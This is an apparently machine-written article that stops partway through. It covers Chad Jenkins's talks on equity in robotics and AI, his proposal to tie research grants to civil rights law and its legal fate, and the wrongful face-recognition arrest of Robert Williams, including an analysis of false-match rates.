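# Chad Jenkins's public talks on diversity and equity in robotics and AI

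## Chad Jenkins and the talks he has given

Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, who goes by Chad, is a professor of robotics and of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan. He researches robots that help people in ordinary rooms. Since June 2020 he has also given public talks on race, opportunity and AI, arguing that who gets to build robots and AI affects whom these machines serve and whom they harm. He makes this argument as an engineer, and in *Understanding Robotics Research and Education* (2026), a published conversation with the computing researcher Jay Cunningham, he described himself as "an amateur ethicist at best".

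Jenkins came to robotics through video games. He got an Atari console on Christmas Day 1981 and wanted to write games for it, though he knew no engineers and doubted that he was smart enough. He studied at Alma College, a small liberal arts college in Michigan, and then at Georgia Tech, where two professors pointed out that he could use what he knew about simulating game worlds to control real robots. He earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2003, taught at Brown University from 2004 to 2015, and then moved to the University of Michigan. His parents went to school under segregation, and he counts himself a beneficiary of the civil rights movement, which partly explains why he talks about civil rights law where many of his colleagues would talk about AI ethics.

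He specialises in robot learning from demonstration. A robot watches a person perform a task, and software turns what the robot saw into something it can do alone. Before this, according to *Who Trains the Robots?*, a profile by USC Viterbi, his old engineering school, researchers had to move a robot's arm by hand through motions such as a tennis swing. At Brown, his group taught a robot to dance the Cabbage Patch by having it watch people. In his later work, semantic robot programming, the user shows the robot a finished arrangement, such as a laid tray, and the robot works out its own way to produce it from whatever clutter it finds, rather than copying movements. People who have never written code could then teach a robot a new task.

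To tidy a shelf, a robot has to know what is on it. Many systems leave this to a neural network, which learns from large numbers of examples and whose reasoning is hard to inspect. In the system Jenkins showed at Indiana University in October 2024, a neural network makes only the first guess at what each object is and how it is positioned. A second program, called a particle filter, then compares many possible guesses with what the camera sees. When the robot makes a mistake, the team can find where it went wrong and correct it. As an example, Jenkins described a robot that sorted household goods and put Comet, a kitchen cleaner, with the laundry room items. He joked that this wasn't the robot's fault, because his students don't do laundry or dishes. The joke also illustrates his larger argument, since the robot sorted by what its builders knew about housework.

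Jenkins also holds or has held many posts in his field's professional organizations. The Tapia Conference's *Chad Jenkins* (2024) lists him as vice president for educational activities at the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a member from 2019 to 2022 of the Computing Community Consortium, which seeks agreement among computer scientists on long-range research goals, and founding editor-in-chief, from 2016, of a journal on human-robot interaction. He sits on the Computing Research Association's committee on widening participation, where he helped found an early-career award in memory of Clarence "Skip" Ellis, the first Black American to earn a doctorate in computer science. He was program chair of AAAI-26, an AI conference that drew roughly 30,000 submissions. He co-founded BlackInComputing.org, which published an open letter on racism in the field in June 2020. He also led the design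 of Michigan's undergraduate robotics major, launched in 2022. *The Michigan Robotics Undergraduate Curriculum* (Jenkins, Grizzle and colleagues, 2023) names equity and excellence as the major's highest priorities.

Jenkins has criticized peer review and the way universities reward their professors, and he has helped to run both. He therefore knows them first-hand and has had more chances than most critics to change them from inside. At Indiana, he said that he and his co-editor, Selma Šabanović, had tried to make reviewing at their journal more humane.

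### Henry Evans and the drone

Jenkins often tells the story of Henry Evans in his talks, as do people who introduce him. Evans was a chief financial officer in Silicon Valley until August 2002, when a stroke-like attack left him, at 40, quadriplegic and unable to speak. He can still move his head a little, which lets him control a cursor through a tracking device. After seeing the roboticist Charlie Kemp on television with a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, Evans emailed him and Steve Cousins of Willow Garage, the company that made the robot. Together they started the Robots for Humanity project. Evans used the PR2 to scratch his own itches and shave himself for the first time in ten years. Kemp's interfaces drew on Jenkins's work on rosbridge, a protocol that lets ordinary web software exchange messages with robots, so a web page can control one.

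A colleague at Willow Garage then put Evans in touch with Jenkins. As Jenkins told it at Indiana, he bought a drone at a Palo Alto mall and wrote a simple web page that showed the view from its front camera. He made the buttons large because Evans points with a tracker on his glasses and clicks with his thumb. Then he took the drone to Evans's house. Evans flew it into his garden, which he could not enter in his wheelchair, and up to the roof to look at solar panels he had owned for years but never seen.

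In October 2013 Jenkins and Evans gave a talk together at TEDxMidAtlantic in Washington, *Meet the robots for humanity*. Evans appeared through a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels, and flew a drone on the stage from his bed in California, some 3,000 miles away. The drone was an off-the-shelf model that cost about $300, although TED's summary credits Jenkins's team with creating it. The interface was new but not flawless, and after the demonstration Jenkins told the audience that there was still "a little ways to go".

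A standard remote control is designed for someone with two working hands, so Evans could not use a machine that could otherwise do what he wanted. Making a control he could use required knowing which movements he could make, not an advance in robotics. His wishes mattered as much as his abilities, since an engineer listing the needs of a paralysed man would probably write down eating and washing and might never think of inspecting the roof. In the TEDx talk, Jenkins described the work as understanding what Evans needs and what the technology can do, and bringing the two together.

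In 2024 Jenkins recalled that Evans had asked to fly drones. But in their 2013 talk, Evans and Jenkins said that Jenkins first showed Evans how easy drones were to buy and fly, and only then did Evans see what they could do for bedridden people. If the 2013 account is right, the need became clear only after someone who knew the technology met someone who knew what being bedridden was like. That account arguably suits Jenkins's purposes better, because a questionnaire could not have replaced the meeting.

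Šabanović, who hosted his second Indiana lecture, has her students watch the video as one of their first assignments, as a real case of user-centred design. In the Patten Foundation's transcript of that evening, she concludes more broadly that robots have to work for everybody if they are to work for any of us. The case is too limited to support that conclusion, because it concerns one man, with an MBA from Stanford and the confidence to write to robotics professors, and nobody ran a trial. According to *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* (2014), a second quadriplegic user, Stuart Turner in Manchester, also flew a drone around the Brown lab over the internet, "often into the walls, floor, or passing students".

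The work with Evans also doesn't settle whether the make-up of a design team matters, as Jenkins would argue from 2020 on. Jenkins is not quadriplegic, but he built something that suited Evans, a quadriplegic man, by listening to him. One could reply that Evans was in effect on the team, since he had helped to start the project. But then the result depends on who gets onto the team, and most people in Evans's condition have no roboticist to email. In his 2013 talk, Jenkins proposed cheap hardware and free software so that anybody could join in. He did not discuss race or civil rights in that talk.

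### The talks and what survives of them

Jenkins spoke about racism and robotics in June 2020, about three weeks after the killing of George Floyd, on an online panel organized by the nonprofit Silicon Valley Robotics. Robohub's *Conversation on racism and robotics* (2020) includes his notes for the panel. The date was almost certainly Tuesday 16 June, because the notes say that a Supreme Court ruling on job discrimination, issued on 15 June, came "yesterday", and VentureBeat reported that the panel took place on a Tuesday evening.

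The lecture he repeated most in the following year was "That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives". He gave it to the online seminar series Robotics Today on 12 March 2021. An email from Hatton and Dietterich (2021), *Robotics seminar Friday, March 12*, confirms the date, and Robohub's *Chad Jenkins' talk* (2021) carried the video four days later. He also gave the lecture at Illinois, probably in autumn 2021, though the exact date is uncertain. The university's recording page, *That Ain't Right*, is undated, but the Siebel School's series listing, *Equity & Justice in Computing Lectures*, places it next to a talk by Jeffrey Forbes, which the school's calendar dates to 20 October 2021. The only source for the third talk is an announcement, Cal Poly's *That Ain't Right* (2021), which scheduled it for 17 November.

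In two lectures in early 2022, Jenkins combined his technical work with the argument about opportunity. They were announced in the University of Toronto's *Computer Science Distinguished Lecture Series* (2022) and the National Science Foundation's *Semantic Robot Programming and the Irresistible Tastiness of Seed Corn* (2022). In October 2024 he gave two Patten lectures, part of a long-standing public series at Indiana University. He gave the second on Halloween and referred in it to the first as "Tuesday", so the dates were 29 and 31 October. His latest listed lecture is at his own university, and MIDAS's *Defining the Discipline of Robotics for Excellence and Equity* (2026) announced it for 5 November 2026. No report or recording has turned up to confirm that it took place.

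| Date | Venue | Title | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020, probably the 16th | Silicon Valley Robotics, online panel | Conversation on racism and robotics | Jenkins's notes (Robohub); press quotations (VentureBeat) |
| 12 March 2021 | Robotics Today, online | That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives | Abstract and video (Robohub) |
| Probably autumn 2021 | University of Illinois | That Ain't Right | Abstract and recording (Jenkins) |
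| 17 November 2021, as announced | Cal Poly, online | That Ain't Right | Abstract (Cal Poly) |
| 13 January 2022 | University of Toronto | Semantic Robot Programming... and Maybe Making the World a Better Place | Abstract (University of Toronto) |
| 3 March 2022 | National Science Foundation, online | Semantic Robot Programming and the Irresistible Tastiness of Seed Corn | Abstract (National Science Foundation) |
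| 29 October 2024 | Indiana University, first Patten lecture | Defining the Discipline of Robotics for Excellence and Equity through Humanoid Robotics | Video and machine transcript (Jenkins) |
| 31 October 2024 | Indiana University, second Patten lecture | AI - Pick Two: Fast, Cheap, or Good? | Video and machine transcript (Patten Foundation) |
| 5 November 2026, as announced | University of Michigan | Defining the Discipline of Robotics for Excellence and Equity in an AI-driven World | Abstract (MIDAS) |

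The record is thinner than its nine rows suggest. The three abstracts of "That Ain't Right" are the same text with cuts, so they amount to one statement of his view. The Toronto and National Science Foundation abstracts also share most of their wording, although the Toronto abstract gives civil rights law one closing sentence and the National Science Foundation abstract, seven weeks later, gives it a whole paragraph. Abstracts also show only what Jenkins meant to say some weeks beforehand, and he can run out of time, as he did at Indiana, where he skipped many slides. The abstract for November 2026 mentions equity only in the title.

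Only the Indiana lectures have full transcripts, which software generated with many errors. The Patten lectures become the "patent" lectures, rosbridge becomes "Ross Bridge", and Evans's age when he had his attack is given as "about four" instead of forty. In one place "disparate impact", a term central to much of the argument, appears as "district impact". Figures are the least reliable. The small teaching robot Jenkins described in the second lecture costs $360 on one page and "three hundred six dollars" on another. Important wording needs to be checked against the videos.

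The table omits some occasions because nobody seems to have recorded what Jenkins said about equity. The Tapia Conference, a yearly meeting on diversity in computing, gave him its Richard A. Tapia Award in 2024. *Celebrate Diversity with CRA at Tapia 2024* (Lashlee, 2024) announced the ceremony for 20 September in San Diego, but no acceptance speech has been found. *The Future of Robotics and Autonomy* (Gill, 2025) summarises a panel at a Computing Community Consortium symposium where he spoke about humanoid robots, funding many different ideas and teaching mathematics. He has also mentioned an invited talk at a humanoid robotics conference in Austin, Texas, but his story about it concerns the chain he wore to celebrate Michigan's football season.

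### Terms used in the talks

Jenkins contrasts the teaching loads at different American universities. He teaches one course a semester at Michigan, an R1 university, meaning one in the top category of research activity. At historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) such as Howard and Morehouse, and at other colleges that concentrate on teaching, he says the load is three to five courses a semester, which leaves little time to develop a new one in robotics. His remedy is the distributed teaching collaborative, in which teachers at several universities develop a course together and each then offers it locally as their own, so a Morehouse student takes it as a Morehouse course from a Morehouse professor.

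Jenkins uses "model-based AI" to mean systems that reason with explicit maps, rules or probabilities. His usual example is Google Maps, which represents the roads as a network of points and links and searches it for the shortest route. If the route is bad, someone can look up which link was wrong. He contrasts this with neural networks, whose failures are hard to predict. He concedes that model-based systems can take exponentially longer to search as the task grows.

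The remaining terms come from law. Jenkins prefers the standard of equal opportunity, which means fair access to education, research and jobs. In an interview for Michigan Engineering's *Technology that serves all*, he called extending it to computing "just the next step in the civil rights struggle". Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title IX, from 1972, bars sex discrimination in federally funded education programmes.

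Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. An example is a professor who chooses between two equally good applicants to his lab by rejecting one because she is Black. Disparate impact can occur without that motive. If the professor takes only students who have passed his own course, the rule applies to students of every race, but it excludes everyone at an HBCU where the course isn't offered, and the lab may end up with hardly any Black members.

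Jenkins mostly criticizes his field for its disparate impact, a term he uses broadly for the overall effect of a system. At Indiana he gave the example of a National Science Foundation meeting on robotics where, by his count, he was one of eight minority participants among 257 people, about 3 per cent. He added that this was a high point. Such a headcount shows that the outcome is lopsided but not which rule or habit caused it, which a court or a funding agency would want to know before acting.

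## Tying research money to civil rights law, 2020 to 2022

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after the killing of George Floyd, a group of Black computer scientists published an open letter about racism in their field. Jenkins contributed to it, according to the University of Michigan's *Black computer scientists, including U-M professors, call to dismantle racism* (2020), and he is the fourth signatory. Much of Black in Computing's *An Open Letter & Call to Action to the Computing Community* (2020) describes daily working life, such as campus police harassing Black students on their way into a lab, or a department handing all its diversity work to its only Black professor. Most of the demands are about making classrooms and workplaces welcoming. Jenkins took up the demand that organizations receiving public money comply with existing civil rights statutes, with review bodies to collect data and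 "certify equitable outcomes".

More than 700 people eventually signed the letter. Some months later, its initiators looked back in *Reflections on Black in Computing*, published in Communications of the ACM, and found "little real action beyond initial statements".

About a week after the letter came out, Jenkins spoke on the Silicon Valley Robotics panel. He noted that the Voting Rights Act and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, both date from 1965. Since then, he said, computing power and incarceration had both grown exponentially. He took the second point from Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow*, which treats mass imprisonment as a successor to segregation. VentureBeat quoted his fear that AI and large-scale computing were building "the future Jim Crow". The two growth rates are not comparable, since the US prison population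 grew roughly eightfold from the early 1970s to its peak around 2009 and then fell, while chips improved by factors of millions. But his warning depends only on a weaker claim, that cheap computing makes it cheap to watch and sort people, and that those the police already watch most will probably feel the effects first.

He spoke mostly about how professors spend their time. In his notes for Robohub, he argued that universities ask too much of professors, much as society asks too much of the police. He said professors therefore have to choose between cultivating the people who control grants, jobs and peer review, and mentoring students the field has tended to leave out. Choosing to mentor doesn't help their careers, and he called it a professional sacrifice. He told Michigan Engineering that minority faculty were tired from carrying more than their share.

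As a stopgap, he suggested that universities refuse sabbaticals to professors who want to spend them at companies with a poor record on equal opportunity, and he named OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He gave no figures for either company. The penalty would also fall on the professor, and the company could get around it by hiring the professor outright.

Jenkins wanted to change what universities get paid for, while his fellow panellists made other proposals. Maynard Holliday, who co-founded a technology unit at the Pentagon, asked companies to tie executives' pay to diversity figures and endorsed an "algorithmic bill of rights" for people subject to decisions made by software. Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines asked roboticists to build nothing for the police, arguing that even harmless machines would make policing look better than it is.

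### The op-ed of August 2020

Two months later he turned this into a proposal. Congress was considering bills that would put up to $100 billion into AI and quantum computing, and in *Before we put $100 billion into AI*, an op-ed for VentureBeat, Jenkins complained that the bills spoke of ethics, fairness and transparency, words he found too vague to enforce. He wanted equal opportunity in their place. His argument goes roughly like this:

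1. Federal grants shape universities. They bring a professor prestige and the money to hire graduate students, some of whom become the next professors.
2. Universities supply the people who build AI. Research labs train them directly, and the same researchers teach the classes from which companies recruit.
3. Funders reward technical results. Equal opportunity is "at best, a secondary consideration".
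4. Civil rights law already requires equal opportunity of anyone who takes federal money.

Jenkins argued that a lab or degree programme that fails to provide equal opportunity should lose its eligibility for grants. He would stop funding researchers in departments with only token numbers of Black graduates, and anyone who had received millions in taxpayer money without ever mentoring a Black student through to graduation. He would reward researchers who combine inclusion with excellent science. He based these proposals on his belief that diverse teams build better systems, and cited the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in support.

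The first two premises are sound enough, and they explain why he focused on grants even though his complaint was partly about companies. Title VI does not cover a firm that takes no federal money, but such a firm still hires graduates of universities that do. The third premise is somewhat overstated. Since 1997, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has asked reviewers to weigh a proposal's wider benefits to society, which can include bringing more people into science. Jenkins could fairly answer that few professors have ever lost a grant over this criterion.

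The mentoring test is unreliable for small numbers of students. Jenkins told Michigan Engineering that only 2 or 3 per cent of his own university's computer science majors were Black. If a professor picks 20 research students at random over a career from a pool that is 3 per cent Black, the chance that none of them is Black is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. The rule would thus disqualify more than half of such professors, even though they chose without bias. The test is more informative for a whole department, since one that graduates 500 students from the same pool should expect about 15 Black graduates, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for having only two. Jenkins would probably reply that the pool can change, and that professors with grants at stake would work to enlarge it. That is a reasonable hope, but the rule would then penalize people for failing to recruit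 rather than for discriminating.

In the Michigan Engineering interview, Jenkins made a milder proposal that every grant application show how the professor was complying with civil rights statutes in the classroom and the lab. This requirement would have avoided the arithmetic above, but professors could have satisfied it more easily with a well-written paragraph.

Jenkins called the fix simple but said it wouldn't happen by itself, because scientists sit on the panels that award money to other scientists. He compared this to "the police policing the police". He included himself, recalling how proud he had been to shake President Bush's hand in 2007 and to win a federal robotics grant in 2016. He said the funding agencies would ideally enforce the rule. If they didn't, he suggested an independent agency to analyse and enforce equal opportunity across all federal research programmes, though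 he noted that he was neither a lawyer nor a civil servant.

He also wrote that taxpayers should treat a university department like a stock, which nobody would keep buying if it had stagnated for years. He returned to the comparison in October 2024, when someone at his second Indiana lecture asked whether better AI would need conceptual breakthroughs. He answered that "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] is an investment strategy" and joked that he would sell any doubters his Bernie Madoff stock and his Bear Stearns shares from 2007.

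Jenkins's advice to the investor had changed from selling what performed badly, in 2020, to holding a bit of everything, in 2024, because nobody can tell in advance what will grow. Earlier in the lecture, according to Indiana University's transcript, he gave the good example of neural network pioneers who had to leave the United States to find support for ideas that looked eccentric at the time. This supports funding a variety of ideas. It supports funding a variety of people only if people from different backgrounds tend to pursue different ideas, which may well be true, but the comparison with the stock market doesn't establish it. The 2020 advice has a different problem, because a department that loses its grants can no longer pay its graduate students, including any who are Black.

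### Peer review and the seed corn

In March 2022 Jenkins made the argument to the National Science Foundation. In the abstract, which Hunter (2022) reproduced in *Odest Chadwicke Jenkins* for the Computing Community Consortium, he argued that peer review rewards scientists for eating their seed corn, the part of a harvest that a farmer keeps for planting. He said reviewers favour quick results and "existing ideas and people", while work for the long-term health of the field ends up in "a null space". When a robot arm holds a cup still, its null space contains the elbow movements that leave the cup where it is. By analogy, a professor may look after students as long as this doesn't disturb the main task.

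Jenkins then listed the underrepresentation of minorities as one symptom among several, along with cut-throat competition in computer science degrees, mistreatment of students and colleagues, reviewers who collude to get each other's papers accepted, and research that stagnates. This was a shrewd way to address a funding agency, because a scientist with no interest in race may still be sick of bad reviewing. The list also gives him a reply to anyone who says he would bring politics into a fair system.

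The wider case relies less on civil rights law, however. Title VI does not cover collusion among reviewers, and a field could fix its reviewing and still have hardly any Black professors. The abstract offers no evidence that the symptoms share a cause. It recommends living up to the "spirit" of the civil rights movement as well as its statutes, and does not include the threat to cut off grants.

### Whether Title VI reaches unequal outcomes

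Jenkins told Michigan Engineering that avoiding explicit discrimination isn't enough under Title VI, and that a university has to show that its federal funding has an equitable outcome. Whether he was right depends on whether one means the statute itself or the rules that agencies wrote under it.

The statute requires agencies to issue rules carrying out its ban on discrimination. Starting in 1964, those rules also barred methods that had the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court treated it as beyond dispute that the statute bans only intentional discrimination. It assumed, without deciding, that the rules on effects were valid, but held that private parties could not sue under them. After that, only the government could enforce those rules, as the National Law Review explains.

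Jenkins was therefore partly right in 2020. An agency could have investigated a professor who accepted only students from his own course, even if he bore no ill will. But it would have had to show that this rule caused the disparity, and the university could have defended the rule by showing a good educational reason for it. The law never required a research lab to resemble the American population. The job discrimination ruling that Jenkins had praised in his panel notes was also a weak model, because it came under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act on employment. Congress wrote a disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991 but has never done so for Title VI.

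The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* made his stricter proposal much riskier. The Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully in weighing applicants' race. Any use of race now has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it. A rule that makes grants depend on having mentored a Black student would probably fail that test. Under such a rule, a professor with one place in the lab, two equally good applicants and a grant renewal due next year would have a reason to choose by race. An applicant rejected for that reason would have suffered disparate treatment, which Title VI forbids. The ruling concerned admissions, not research grants, so some doubt remains. A funder would take less legal risk by asking about conduct, such as whether a lab advertises its places widely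 or takes students from colleges that don't teach robotics.

The federal government has since removed its rules on unequal effects as well. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, and in December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The department argued that a university that fears liability for unequal results will balance its numbers by race, and that this is itself discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury noted a tension with the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which had told recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of their neutral criteria. The Department of Education and the Department of Health and Human Services followed the Department of Justice in July 2026.

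The National Science Foundation narrowed its anti-discrimination rules on 4 August 2026. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *NSF narrows anti-discrimination rules in grantmaking process* that it also deleted a clause that had let grant recipients consider race to overcome past barriers. Lindsey Tepe of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, objected that people will now have to prove intent, which is much harder, and that the foundation had allowed no public comment. The foundation's own figures suggest it had made little use of these powers. Fewer than 30 per cent of the civil rights complaints it had received since 2017 alleged a breach of Title VI. It dismissed 64 per cent of those and investigated only 1.5 per cent. These figures could show that the rules did little, or they could support Jenkins's complaint that nobody enforced them.

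Jenkins wanted existing law enforced, but the main funder of academic computer science no longer has a rule on unequal outcomes to enforce. A later administration could restore the rules, but since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and after *Sandoval* they would almost certainly read Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. An independent agency of the kind he proposed would face the same obstacle unless Congress amended Title VI.

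The executive order also damages Jenkins's case for plain legal language. He had preferred the term "equal opportunity" to "fairness" because he thought it more precise. Five years later, the order, titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", used the phrase "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" to justify removing the rules he had relied on.

### The merit objection

*In Defense of Merit in Science* (Abbot, Bikfalvi and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case against proposals like his. Its 29 authors include the economist Glenn Loury and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl invented belief propagation, the family of methods that Jenkins said at the end of his op-ed he would much rather be arguing about. The authors argue that evidence decides whether a scientific claim is true, regardless of the scientist's identity, so funders should judge a proposal by its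 ideas, its methods and the applicants' record. In their view, selecting people by identity takes opportunities from those who have earned them and leaves successful minority scientists under suspicion of not having earned theirs. They also deny that a disparity proves discrimination, pointing out that Asian Americans earn more advanced degrees than white Americans and nobody concludes that the country is run in favour of Asians.

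The point about truth hardly applies to Jenkins, who never claims that how well a robot's software works depends on who wrote the proof. The points about disparities and funding do apply. He tends to infer failed opportunity directly from low numbers, and his rule would require an agency to reject even the best proposal if it came from a department that didn't qualify, which might harm patients or taxpayers.

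The two sides are closer on mentoring than their tone suggests, though they disagree over whether the students' race should count. Abbot and colleagues count mentoring as part of merit, and would measure it by what becomes of a professor's students, including their papers, degrees and jobs. They also call it unjust not to find and nurture talent wherever it is. A funder could adopt both ideas now, and doing so would ease the professor's dilemma that Jenkins described in June 2020.

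Some of the published replies don't help much with this question. In *Responding to "In defense of merit in science"*, Stewart accuses the paper of blaming Māori and other groups for an imaginary attack on science, and says that such essays have racist effects whether or not their authors intend them. That may be a fair complaint about the rhetoric, but it doesn't help a funding agency decide what to do. An article in The Conversation, answering a newspaper piece by two of that paper's authors, calls the notion of merit the real threat to science. Jenkins had already made a more useful reply in his seed corn abstract. If reviewers favour people who are already established, a track record partly measures earlier luck, since a first grant makes the second easier to win. This is a good reason to repair peer review, perhaps by hiding applicants' names in the first round, but a weaker reason to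 add a test based on race.

### The foundation's own trial

The National Science Foundation was already trying a mild version of Jenkins's idea when he spoke there in 2022. Its computing directorate had begun an effort to broaden participation in 2017, according to the University of Arizona's *Broadening Participation in Computing (BPC)*. *Challenges and Successes in Writing BPC Plans for NSF Proposals* records that in 2021 the directorate started requiring a plan for broadening participation with all medium and larger proposals in its main programmes. Computer science departments wrote shared plans that professors could attach to their applications.

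The requirement left out almost everything in the op-ed that would have hurt applicants. They had to say what they intended to do, and those who had done nothing so far were still eligible. NCWIT's *BPCNet* (2021), a guide for applicants, lists women, several racial and ethnic groups, disabled people and people from poor backgrounds, and allows other groups that matter locally, such as rural populations. A department could have met the requirement in full without teaching one more Black student. The range of groups also made the plans much easier to defend in court than a count by race would have been.

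The foundation hired the research company Westat to find out whether the plans worked. Westat's *Reminder Email for Interviews* describes a survey of grant holders followed by interviews about 30 projects, but no findings have turned up. In July 2025, after about four years, the foundation stopped requiring computer scientists to submit a plan to include more people. The new call for proposals, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), offers up to $280 million a year. It still cites the foundation's legal mandate to broaden participation in science, and it encourages applications from states that have historically won little federal research money. BPCnet's *A Message to Our Community* announced that the website supporting the plans had closed on 21 November 2025.

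## Who pays for AI's mistakes, in talks from 2021 to 2024

In the abstract of "That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives", which Robohub published in March 2021, Jenkins asked who will pay for the likely mistakes of AI systems and for their "potential misuse". He began by listing a few new ideas in robotics that fascinated him and that he would rather have talked about, but he considered this question larger. He offered two remedies, enforcing civil rights law in research funding and building AI whose reasoning people can inspect.

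Better software reduces mistakes, but it can make misuse easier. A police force that wants to track everyone at a protest, for example, needs a system that recognises faces correctly.

Jenkins returned to the question in his second Indiana lecture, on 31 October 2024, with a film director's rule that a studio can have a film cheap, fast or good, and should pick two. He had heard it from one of two colleagues with whom he was preparing a briefing on AI. She credited Martin Scorsese and *The Godfather*, but Jenkins looked it up and found that the line came from Hal Needham, who made *Smokey and the Bandit*.

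Jenkins described people as fast and good but not cheap, and model-based AI, such as Google Maps, as good but slow on large tasks. He described neural networks as fast and cheap. They work most of the time, but by "good" Jenkins meant that you can trust the particular answer in front of you. His main example was the arrest of Robert Williams, which happened on Jenkins's 46th birthday.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

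On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later the Detroit police sent stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police, who searched for the face in a database of about 49 million photographs. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) gives the fullest account of that search. King, a researcher who used to run face recognition projects for US intelligence agencies, wrote it for Williams's lawyers.

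The state police used two matching programs, and each returned 243 candidates. An old driving licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list. His current licence photo was in the database but appeared on neither list. A separate FBI system returned no candidates. King estimated that the thief's face was about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely when that distance is below 35 pixels. An analyst rated the picture "poor" but picked Williams, and a supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification.

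Jenkins told the story on both evenings at Indiana and got some of it wrong. The crime was shoplifting, which the prosecutor charged as first-degree retail fraud, but he called it a burglary on the first evening and a robbery on the second. The police released Williams on a personal bond after about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the charges, but Jenkins said it took a lot of legal work to get him released.

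His most important error was to say that police arrested Williams purely because of the software, when there was also a photo line-up. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Williams's lawyers allege that the detective never got an eyewitness to look at the photographs, although a salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Instead, he showed six photographs to a security consultant who had only watched the video. She had already heard that face recognition had found a match, and she compared the photographs with a still she had brought. The detective then asked for a warrant without mentioning that she wasn't an eyewitness.

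The correction shifts much of the blame from the neural network to the people who used it, but it doesn't make the case against Williams sound. The consultant relied on the same poor footage as the software, and a search for similar faces will naturally put a lookalike in the line-up. Nothing independent of the search pointed to Williams, so Jenkins was close to right about the evidence, even though he left out a step.

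Detroit settled on 28 June 2024, four months before the Indiana lectures, and agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as reported by White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city also accepted new rules, which the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out:

- Police may not hold a line-up on the strength of a face recognition lead alone, and a lead plus a line-up is never enough for an arrest warrant.
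- Two supervisors must approve a warrant request, which has to document the independent evidence.
- Analysts must record the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the same person the search failed to return.
- Witnesses see one photograph at a time, and nobody may tell them that face recognition produced a lead.
- The department must train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get a warrant.

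A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The rule about other photographs would have immediately shown that the Williams lead was weak.

Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him overnight in a crowded cell. Detroit's taxpayers, most of whom are Black, then paid for the mistake. Williams did not sue the software companies or the state police. His was one of three known wrongful arrests of this kind in the city, all of Black people, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine across the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because an accused person may never learn that police ran a face recognition search.

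### Right 99 per cent of the time

Jenkins asked his audience to suppose that a face recognition system is right 99 per cent of the time, then asked whether anyone could say when it would be wrong. His example understates the problem, because if the 1 per cent is the chance of wrongly matching a face to any one stranger's photograph, a search through a million strangers' photographs should produce about 10,000 false matches.

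More generally, if the chance of a false match in one comparison is p, and the search makes N comparisons, one expects N × p false matches. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a million photographs:

| False matches per comparison | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

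Michigan's database was 49 times larger. Even with the best rate in the table, a search of that size would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false match. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these programs, gives one example of an algorithm that fits this kind of model and one that doesn't.

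The Detroit search was worse than the table suggests, because the table is based on a system that reports only faces above some threshold of similarity. The state police had set theirs up to produce leads, so it filled its lists however weak the resemblance, and "right 99 per cent of the time" doesn't describe anything it does. King points out that up to 242 of the 243 people on a list were innocent even if the thief was in the database, and that all of them were if he wasn't.

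Error rates also differ between groups. NIST tests how often programs wrongly match people who aren't in a database, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) breaks the results down by sex and region of birth. In the examples it highlights, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high as for Eastern European women, and the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A police department can therefore avoid much of the disparity by choosing its software carefully.

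NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases, because a group with more photographs offers more chances of a false match. The test database held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If false matches mostly occur within a group, correcting for group size would bring the two large ratios much closer together, to around 50 or 60. The figure of 19 would then understate the problem for West African women.

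The tests don't show how much race contributed to Williams's arrest, because they used good photographs and a threshold, and the Detroit search had neither. In their own research, King and his colleagues had found higher false match rates for African Americans. They concluded that skin tone contributes to the difference, but couldn't establish that it was the whole cause.

### The flight to Washington

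Jenkins illustrated the trade-off by asking his audience to choose between two flights from Seattle to Washington, DC. The first, with human crews, controllers and mechanics, would cost $500, take ten hours door to door and leave on time 85 per cent of the time. The second, with AI in all those jobs, would cost $50, take six hours and leave on time 98 per cent of the time. About half the audience chose the AI flight.

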